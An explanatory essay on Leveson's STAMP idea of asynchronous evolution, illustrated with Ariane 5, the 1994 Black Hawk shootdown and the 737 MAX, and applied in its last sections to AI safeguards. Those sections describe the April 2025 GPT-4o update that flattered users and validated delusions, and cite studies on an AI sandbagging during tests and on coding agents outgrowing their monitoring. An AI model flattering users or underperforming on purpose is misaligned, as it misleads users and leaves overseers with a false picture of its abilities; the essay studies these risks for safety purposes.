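# Asynchronous evolution in Leveson's STAMP accident model, and its application to AI

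## What asynchronous evolution means in Leveson's accident model

Asynchronous evolution is a cause of accidents in which one part of a system changes but other parts that should change with it do not. For example, a factory may switch to a new raw material but keep operating instructions that suited the old one. Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied accidents at work, wrote about the pattern in 1987. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adopted the term in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and applied it to the people, rules and machines that keep a system safe. The pattern can also arise when a company replaces an artificial intelligence (AI) model but keeps the safeguards it built around the previous one.

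Asynchronous evolution is a term from Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over how a system behaves. Most older methods start from a component that breaks or a person who makes a mistake, and follow the chain of events from there. That worked reasonably well for simple electromechanical machines, but software does not wear out, and an accident can happen even when the safety equipment works as designed. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes one such accident, the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The automatic protection system and the pressure relief valves did what their designers intended, but the design was inadequate.

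### From one control loop to a safety control structure

One example in Leveson's book is a chemical reactor that must stay below a certain temperature. A water-fed condenser controls the temperature, so water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. This rule is a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to be safe.

Suppose a computer program operates the water valve and the catalyst valve. The program is the controller, a role that a person or an organisation can also fill. The program's commands to the valves are control actions, and the reaction in the vessel is the controlled process. Sensors send back temperature and flow readings as feedback. The program uses this feedback to update its process model, which is the information it holds about the current state of the process and the ways that state can change. It uses the model to work out the next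 command. If the model has the water valve open when the valve is shut, the program will let catalyst into an uncooled reactor.

Leveson sorts inadequate control actions into four kinds, all of which the reactor can illustrate:

- The controller gives an unsafe command. The program opens the catalyst valve while the water is off.
- The controller leaves out an action that safety requires. The program never opens the water valve.
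- The controller gives a suitable command too early or too late. The program opens the water valve some minutes after the catalyst valve.
- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long. The program shuts off the water while catalyst is still flowing in.

The same four kinds underlie STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method based on STAMP for finding hazards before an accident.

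An operator supervises the program, a manager instructs and trains the operator, and company executives set the manager's budget and safety policy. Regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations are above the company, and the legislature is above them. Leveson calls this hierarchy of controllers the safety control structure. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback about whether those constraints hold. She draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. The two are linked because a manufacturer has to tell its customers what conditions of use it assumed in its safety analysis.

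Every controller in the hierarchy needs a process model, including the ones far from the machinery. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they follow the safety rules. The chief executive needs less detail, but about more refineries. Both depend on reports from people below them, and Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. She requires that somebody has each responsibility and can carry it out, but does not hold that safety always requires government regulation.

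### The definition and its two forms

In Leveson's model, asynchronous evolution occurs when one part of a system, in this case the safety control structure, "changes without the related necessary changes in other parts". She credits Leplat with observing that many accidents relate to this, citing his chapter "Occupational accident research and systems approach" in *New Technology and Human Error*, a 1987 collection he edited with Jens Rasmussen and Keith Duncan.

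Leveson takes a second idea from the same chapter, that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or a boundary. Leplat's example was an iron and steel plant with frequent accidents at the edge of the blast furnace department. The two ideas plausibly reinforce each other, since people in one department can easily miss a change in a neighboring one.

Asynchronous evolution takes two forms. In the first, someone changes one part of a system, perhaps with great care, but neglects the effects on other parts. Operators lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998 partly because nobody had told them about a functional change to a procedure for spinning down the spacecraft's gyroscopes. The change can also be in how people use a device. Pacemaker developers assumed that patients would be adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the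 device. When doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, the hazard analysis no longer matched the patients.

In the second form, one part of a properly designed system deteriorates without anyone deciding to change it, and everyone else carries on as if it were sound. Leveson gives the example of a town council that relied on elected commissioners to oversee the water supply after the commissioners had lost the expertise to do so. This form is probably harder to catch, because an organisation can require a review before a planned change but will notice deterioration only if someone keeps checking. In both forms, the danger comes from mistaken expectations about the part that has changed or deteriorated.

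Deciding which changes are "necessary" is the difficult part of applying the definition. Most of the system can safely stay as it is after almost any change. Which other parts must change depends on the assumptions behind the existing controls, so Leveson wants engineers to record those assumptions where others can find them. Without such a record, investigators may discover the missing change only after an accident, too late for the concept to help prevent it.

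### Where the idea sits in STAMP

In Leveson's classification of causes, a controller can go wrong because of its inputs from higher levels, its control algorithm or its process model. Control algorithms include human procedures as well as computer code. She discusses asynchronous evolution under unsafe control algorithms, because a procedure that was safe when it was written can become unsafe once the process changes. Incorrect process models are the next category. In principle, asynchronous evolution and an incorrect process model can each occur without the other. An operator can know that a plant has changed but have no suitable procedure for it, and a badly trained operator can misunderstand a plant that has never changed.

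In practice one often leads to the other, as at Moerdijk. Tests had originally shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactors during a restart. Leveson recounts that the catalyst's composition then changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell installations, without an explosion, but designers and operators at Moerdijk still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The operators took the alarms and pressure swings for normal and added more heat. Their process model was wrong because nobody had retested the catalyst after it changed.

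The word "asynchronous" suggests a difference in speed, which is one way for the mismatch to arise. Leveson notes that new technology may enter different parts of a system at different rates. Her example is a 1994 accident over northern Iraq, in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios, whose transmissions the helicopters' older radios could not receive. The F-15s could still use the older radio mode, and their pilots had instructions to switch to it for a list of aircraft types that lacked the new technology, but the list omitted the Black Hawks. If the related change of adding them to the list had been made, the two services could have kept upgrading their radios at different speeds and still communicated.

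A time lag, unlike asynchronous evolution, is a delay inside a control loop, such as the seconds a pilot takes to respond to a collision warning or the wait for a laboratory to analyse a water sample. Lags exist even in systems whose design never changes, and engineers can often allow for them by having the controller act on a prediction. In asynchronous evolution, one part of the system has changed but the necessary change elsewhere has not happened, and often nobody has seen the need for it. The distinction is less clear at the top of the hierarchy, where standards can take years to develop or revise. During that time they may lag behind current technology, leaving the control structure mismatched, so a long enough lag can produce asynchronous evolution. Leveson suggests that when technology changes fast, lower levels may have to add to or modify the controls they receive from above.

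Gradual migration towards higher risk is a broader idea than asynchronous evolution. It occurs when members of a system adapt, step by step, to pressure on money or time until the system as a whole has little margin left. Several mismatches between parts may build up along the way, whereas asynchronous evolution can result from a single change. Leveson has not always distinguished the two. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, used "asynchronous evolution" for "a series of decisions or adaptations" that carries a system into a high-risk state, where almost any small error can cause a major loss. The 2011 definition is narrower and more useful to an investigator, who can look for a part that changed and a related part that did not.

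### Ariane 5

One of Leveson's examples is the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, which is unusually well documented. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

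A control loop steered Ariane 5. An inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The on-board computer used these measurements to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, especially the software.

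One function in this software aligned the measuring platform before launch. It assumed the rocket was standing still at a known position, so its results were meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode so that, if a hold interrupted the last seconds of the countdown, the launch team could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before the command to ignite the main engine, so the function ran until about 47 seconds after that command, about 40 seconds into the flight.

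During those seconds the function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed below that limit, but Ariane 5 had a different early trajectory and built up horizontal velocity five times faster. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command the number overflowed in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then transmitted diagnostic data, which the on-board computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and at 39 seconds aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

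The engineers had considered this type of error, but they could not protect every conversion because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its maximum workload. An analysis found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the source code did not directly mention the reason for leaving them unprotected. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial reference system's specification. The assumption was therefore hard for an outside reviewer to find, and nobody checked it again for the new rocket.

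In Leveson's terms, the trajectory changed but the software did not. She also uses the accident to illustrate incorrect process models, because the on-board computer's model of the rocket's orientation became wrong as soon as the computer treated an error message as data. This happened a fraction of a second after the outdated algorithm caused the first problem. Asynchronous evolution explains only part of the loss. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to shut down the processor after any error "finally proved fatal". The specification required the shutdown because the Ariane programme's engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. A backup running the same software does not protect against a design error, and that weakness did not depend on the change of rocket.

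The supplier could have exposed the problem on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals that matched the planned flight. But the specification did not include the trajectory, and neither the supplier nor the acceptance testers ran such a test. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights. It had planned to include the real inertial reference systems in these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure in a simulation that ran the actual software with trajectory data from the flight.

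## Two accidents in which oversight did not keep up, and Leveson's precautions

In the Ariane 5 accident, software stayed the same while the rocket around it changed. The next two accidents involved far more people. In both, some people knew about a change, but others who needed to know did not.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two Air Force F-15s shot down two Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational mission that patrolled a no-fly zone and protected the Kurds. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that works like an airborne control tower, was tracking traffic in the zone and was responsible for warning fighters about friendly aircraft. Leveson devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* to the accident and uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for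 several of the mismatches behind it.

One mismatch began at the command level in September 1991, when the mission changed and the US command sent more aircraft and withdrew much of the ground force. Staff started to revise the operations plan, but investigators found no evidence that they updated it. The reorganisation also removed the person who handled communication between the Army's helicopter headquarters and the Air Force staff, and nobody took over his duties. Some coordination seems to have continued until January 1994, when the last staff member who did it left.

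Other parts of the operation drifted away from each other lower down:

- **Radio frequencies.** Because of the mismatch in radio technology, commanders had the helicopters stay, as a safety measure, on the frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone. Nobody told the people who wrote the F-15 procedures.
- **Identification codes.** About two years before the accident, Air Force staff decided that aircraft should switch to a different electronic identification code inside the zone. The change appeared in the Air Force's copy of the daily orders but not in the Army's, so the Black Hawks kept using the old code.
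- **Handoffs.** One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them to a second controller when they entered it. Helicopters usually made short trips just inside the border, so the controllers stopped handing them over.
- **Training.** The AWACS crew had practised on a simulator with outdated maps and rules of engagement. Its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

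As a result, nearly everyone had a wrong process model. The F-15 pilots believed they were the first friendly aircraft in the zone that day because their schedule, briefings and a last radio check had all suggested it. The first AWACS controller knew about the helicopters but thought they were near the border. The helicopter pilots had reported their destination by its code name, "Lima", and he did not know that this meant Irbil, a town deep in the zone. The second controller had never spoken to them. The helicopter pilots thought the AWACS was following their route.

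The commander of the whole operation also thought so, and he had better feedback than most. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times and heard the pilots report their positions, with no sign that the controllers were ignoring the code names. He also attended briefings for F-16 pilots, which included the helicopters' flight times. But the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to collect those times, unlike the F-15 squadron across the street. His observations were accurate but did not represent the rest of the operation.

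Asynchronous evolution explains only part of this accident. The lead F-15 pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters during a pass of a few seconds at more than 500 miles per hour. He then fired without consulting the commander's representative aboard the AWACS, although the rules of engagement apparently required him to. Only seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shootdown. The wrong identification code may not have mattered much, since congressional auditors concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply anyway. Nobody has fully explained why they did not.

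### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020).

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added so the MAX would feel to pilots like the previous generation of 737s. MCAS could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. Fortune (2020) reported that in each crash a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly.

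MCAS became more powerful during development. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight, states that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. The original limit was 0.6 degrees, so the software could move the stabiliser about four times as far.

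The Indonesian investigators found that the higher limit caused much more movement than Boeing's original safety assessment specified. Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported from the same investigation that Boeing did not update the assessment in time, which left the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unable to reassess the design. Boeing's hazard analysis also rated an unintended MCAS movement as "Major" in normal flight, a rating that did not require a more rigorous analysis.

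Boeing officials mentioned MCAS in meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that they did not emphasise it. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the changes, but Courthouse News reported that the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the Inspector General they did not. Similarly, in the Black Hawk accident, the Army's flight plans reached the joint command staff but not the Air Force staff who scheduled the fighters.

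Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed, as ASIS International notes in its account of the House committee's final report, and their manuals did not cover it. Yet the safety case relied on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) expressed concern that the accident pilots' responses had not matched the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments.

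The investigators described these problems in terms of assumptions, documents and oversight. Asynchronous evolution is Leveson's term, applied here to their findings. Her definition fits the stabiliser limit well, because Boeing changed the limit without matching changes to the related assessment, FAA review or pilot training. It fits the response time less well, because a 2012 test had cast doubt on that assumption early in the aircraft's development. The definition also does not cover deliberate concealment. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, as well as faulty technical assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

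According to HSToday, the Inspector General found in a later review that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. If so, better compliance alone would not have been enough, because a mismatch can persist even when people follow the procedure.

### Recording assumptions and managing planned changes

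Leveson's first precaution is to write down the assumptions behind a safety analysis while engineers are making the design decisions. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure. Because the record links the assumption to the requirement, engineers can find what to recalculate if traffic becomes denser than assumed.

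The second precaution, management of change, is a procedure for checking how a change would affect safety before anyone makes it. Reviewers look up the recorded assumptions that the change affects, repeat the relevant part of the hazard analysis and revise the controls that no longer fit. The procedure should cover changes to the organisation as well as to equipment. In 1991, reviewers might have listed the departing liaison's duties and assigned each one to someone else. Before the 737 MAX's stabiliser limit was raised, reviewers would have revisited the hazard rating and the pilot training, and gone back to the FAA's certification engineers.

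Most industries already have such procedures, but in Leveson's view companies often don't follow them. One of her examples is the British chemical plant at Flixborough, which exploded in 1974 after workers replaced a reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis. She wants companies to make someone responsible for compliance, and to hold people accountable for skipping the procedure even when no accident follows.

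Leveson's position has changed little since then. In 2026 she wrote that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its environment, and that companies still skip management of change or carry it out without rigour. She also wrote that a review can find only the kinds of causes its method covers. A reviewer who considers only broken components would probably approve a software change that works as designed but is unsafe.

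### Indicators for unplanned changes

Management of change cannot catch unplanned changes, such as the AWACS controllers' gradual abandonment of handoffs. Leveson proposes detecting these with assumption-based leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption on which safety depends has failed or is becoming dangerously weak. Companies often use general indicators instead, such as the number of leaks at a chemical plant. Leveson argues in her 2026 paper that counting leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

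To choose what to monitor, Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She prefers this to estimating a probability because investigators often discover that engineers had known about a hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. She then distinguishes three kinds of preparation:

- A **shaping action** helps keep an assumption true. One example is an interlock that forces two events to happen in the right order. Another is a safety procedure that is easy to perform and hard to omit.
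- A **hedging action** prepares for the possibility that an assumption will fail. Performance audits are an example, because they can show that operators have stopped following a procedure while there is still time to respond.
- A **signpost** is a foreseeable point at which the safety controls may have to change, with a response planned in advance. For MCAS, it could have been any increase above 0.6 degrees, with a new safety assessment as the response. Regulators apply a similar idea when they approve advance plans for updates to medical AI.

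Signposts only work for changes that someone foresees. For the rest, managers have to keep checking during operation whether the assumptions still hold. Leveson wants each indicator to specify the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. She gives the AWACS handoff rule as an example of a requirement to monitor. A complete indicator based on it could look like this:

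- **Assumption:** The controller responsible for the no-fly zone knows about every friendly aircraft in it.
- **How to check:** Compare the helicopters that entered the zone with the handoffs that controllers recorded.
- **When to check:** Every week, and after the first flight of each new AWACS crew.
- **What to do:** If a helicopter entered without a handoff, keep helicopters out of the zone until controllers resume handoffs or the commander approves another reliable way to inform the fighters.

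This check would probably have revealed the problem well before the accident, because skipping the handoff had become normal practice. It also matters who performs the check. The operation already had instructors who flew with each new crew to explain how things really worked in the zone. This was a sensible control against outdated training, but the instructors had come to accept the local habits themselves. A controller testified that one instructor had told the crew to pay no attention to helicopters in the zone. Leveson suggests that an independent organisation may need to do the monitoring, because project managers are under conflicting pressures.

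### Does the label explain only in hindsight?

Organisations change all the time, so an investigator who looks for a change before an accident will almost always find one. The investigator can then point to something that stayed the same and call it the missing "necessary" change. Leveson's observation that accidents usually follow change does not resolve this problem, because it leaves out the changes that no accident followed. Operation Provide Comfort ran for more than three years without an incident, although several of these mismatches were in place for much of that time. Leveson accepts part of the problem, writing that major accidents always have warning signs but that people may recognise them only in hindsight.

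I think this objection succeeds against a loose use of the term.

The objection from hindsight is much weaker when engineers wrote down the assumption before the accident, because anyone can then compare the record with the current system. The original safety assessment for the 737 MAX specified less stabiliser movement than the later design allowed. A reviewer with both documents could have seen the mismatch before either crash, without knowing that one would happen. The same is true of the catalyst at Moerdijk. Leveson argues in her 2026 paper that an indicator checking for changes in the catalyst's composition could have controlled the risk.

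Used this way, the concept yields a falsifiable claim that a particular assumption no longer holds and that a particular control depends on it. It still does not predict which mismatch will lead to an accident, or when. A record also cannot help with assumptions that nobody noticed.

A warning can also fail because nobody acts on it. Six months before the shootdown, Black Hawk pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto their helicopters too often, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the accident. This is why Leveson wants organisations to agree on the response before an indicator goes off, when they are less tempted to explain it away.

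### Evidence that the precautions work

The most direct test described in Leveson's 2015 paper took place at a drinking water treatment plant. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs there and found 43, only 6 of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety management system. This suggests the method finds useful signs that experienced staff have missed, but we can't tell from this result whether the plant became safer.

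It is reasonable to worry about the effort involved, since a complex system rests on many assumptions. Leveson recorded those behind TCAS while helping to certify it and says that the effort was not unreasonable, though she calls this experience anecdotal and "clearly not scientific proof". An early version of her approach identified 250 potential risks in a new safety organisation at NASA, but most of these risks did not need continual monitoring. The Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

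There is better evidence for STPA, which supplies many of the assumptions. In 2026 Leveson described a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, the process industry's usual method of hazard analysis. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the plant opened but missed a valve shut-off requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team anticipated the fire's causes, although it knew nothing about the fire and had only information from before the plant opened. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. The study covered only one plant, and it tested how well experts find hazards, not how well an organisation notices later changes.

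Leveson wrote in 2011 that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, had waived its safety requirements only once in more than 45 years, for a single submarine in 1967, and that the Navy lost that submarine and its crew less than a year later. This supports strict control of exceptions, but a single case cannot show that the waiver caused the loss, and SUBSAFE also relies on audits, certification and training. Leveson reports that STPA is already widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, while scientific evaluation in the process industry is only beginning. She writes that the process industry will need better tools for dealing with technological change even if STAMP turns out not to be the answer.

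## Upgrading an AI model while its safeguards stay the same

Boeing made its stabiliser software more powerful while developing a single aircraft, but AI companies keep changing their models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Any such update can leave a model with safeguards that no longer suit it, such as the tests before launch, the monitoring during use and the limits on what the model may do.

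### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so most of the evidence about what went wrong comes from the company itself.

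OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

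For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of user feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations, as well as fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

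OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual launch checks:

| Check | What it covered | What happened with this update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
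| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it limited the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported even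 delusions and destructive ideas. User feedback led to a quick correction, but only after the update had gone out to a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On 2 May, OpenAI announced that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

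### What had changed, and what had not

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy even before the update, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. A missing test is an inadequate control even if the model never changes, so this case doesn't clearly fit the pattern of a model changing while its tests stay the same.

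Asynchronous evolution better describes two other parts of the case. During training, OpenAI added a reward signal without making sure that the main signal could still restrain sycophancy. The way people used ChatGPT had also changed, and OpenAI wrote that they relied on it for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A flattering model is more dangerous to someone who asks whether to stop taking medication than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. This change in use resembles the pacemaker example, where the kind of patient changed.

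The people who approved the launch had the wrong process model. They believed the update was a modest improvement, and their measurements supported this. A test for sycophancy could have corrected their model before launch. The testers' unease was also a warning, but OpenAI had no rule that gave it enough weight. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, says that letting people raise concerns is not enough to avoid a bad outcome, and that the organisation also has to agree beforehand that such a concern will be decisive. OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but the promise doesn't show how the company will behave when the next launch is at stake.

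### A coding agent inside an AI company

Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o could notice the flattery, but a mismatch between a model and its safeguards may be harder to see when a company uses the model internally to write its own software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for an invented, generic AI company. It examines the risk that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

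The researchers worked only from public material, such as companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and current law. They assumed that the company already monitored its agents, had people review code, restricted what at least some agents could do, and had a way to report incidents. They then applied STPA and two other methods:

- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for gaps in a written description of who controls what.
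- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work and in technology can combine to cause harm, even when nothing has failed.

The STPA analysis produced eight hazards. The relevant one is that "safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Carlucci and colleagues turned this hazard around to get a safety constraint with three levels:

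1. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If the model outgrows the safeguards, the company must detect this and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
3. If the mismatch has already caused losses, the company must stop the model, audit everything it did during that period and repair the harm. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

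The second level comes close to remedying asynchronous evolution, because it lets the company limit the new model until suitable safeguards are ready. This matters because a new model may be ready months before anyone has built them.

The FRAM analysis suggested that the mismatch could arise in two ways, one of them sudden. When the company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitoring still suits the old model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen if staff get access to a new model before testing is complete, or before anyone has updated the monitoring. Ariane 5 had a similar problem with software reused from Ariane 4.

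Controls can also weaken slowly, as people make adjustments over weeks and months that each seem reasonable. They grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody revises the system prompt after an upgrade. The danger is that the same pressures, such as the push for productivity, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent, loosen all the controls at once. One problem may then pass through several layers of protection that the company assumed were independent.

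In Leveson's terms, the sudden gap follows a deliberate change. The slow loosening is mostly deterioration, and it can grow into gradual migration towards higher risk. The two could also reinforce each other, since a new model would be more dangerous if it arrived after the controls had loosened.

The STECA analysis suggests one reason such gaps might persist. Public documents describe the limits on an agent's access and commands, but not who keeps the policies behind those limits up to date. They also name someone who can allow a model's early internal use, but nobody with the authority to restrict it later. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without disclosing them. If a company doesn't have them, an upgrade could leave nobody responsible for a necessary task, as happened in Operation Provide Comfort after its liaison left.

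These are all candidate hazards, which Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed in practice. They did not observe either pattern at a real company. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They did discard one early idea because it proved unrealistic under the controls they had assumed.

The researchers suggest tracking figures that could serve as leading indicators of loosening controls, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. Some of these figures could also help an attacker, so the researchers propose publishing only aggregated or redacted versions and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

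### How an update makes people's beliefs wrong

Carlucci and colleagues concentrate on the safeguards, while *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the person in charge of them. It considers a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. The overseers' process model can become wrong if they misunderstand the AI's goals or abilities, or do not realise what an update has changed.

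In one scenario, people underestimate the AI. It may have gained unexpected abilities, or it may have performed badly on purpose during testing (sandbagging). The overseers then keep safeguards suited to a weaker system. People may also overestimate a model and rely on it for work it can't do.

Barrett and colleagues also describe an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. If an overseer adds a keyword to the agent's instructions, expecting it to flag a few more conversations, the new word might instead change how the agent judges every conversation and make it less accurate overall. The overseer would know exactly which word was added without knowing how it affected the agent. The overseer's process model can also become outdated when nobody has updated the agent, for example if the plotters adopt a new code that the agent does not recognise.

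Neither paper uses the term "asynchronous evolution", nor do OpenAI's two statements. Applying it to their findings is an interpretation, though a fairly close one. One of the causes Barrett and colleagues list is control algorithms that become inadequate because the controlled process has changed, and Leveson discusses asynchronous evolution under the same cause. They also cite her on process models that become outdated, and recommend audits and management of change. The two papers share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

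### Objections to using STPA on AI

One objection is that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is normal for qualitative safety methods, which try to make an analyst's judgements easy to inspect but can't remove them. Their analysis had an extra source of variation because they used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and another instance of it to sort these into about 30 types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

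Their reply is good enough for finding possible hazards, but it gives no assurance that the search was complete. Recording assumptions would reduce disagreement over a particular mismatch, because any two reviewers could check whether a company still uses the model for which it set its alert thresholds.

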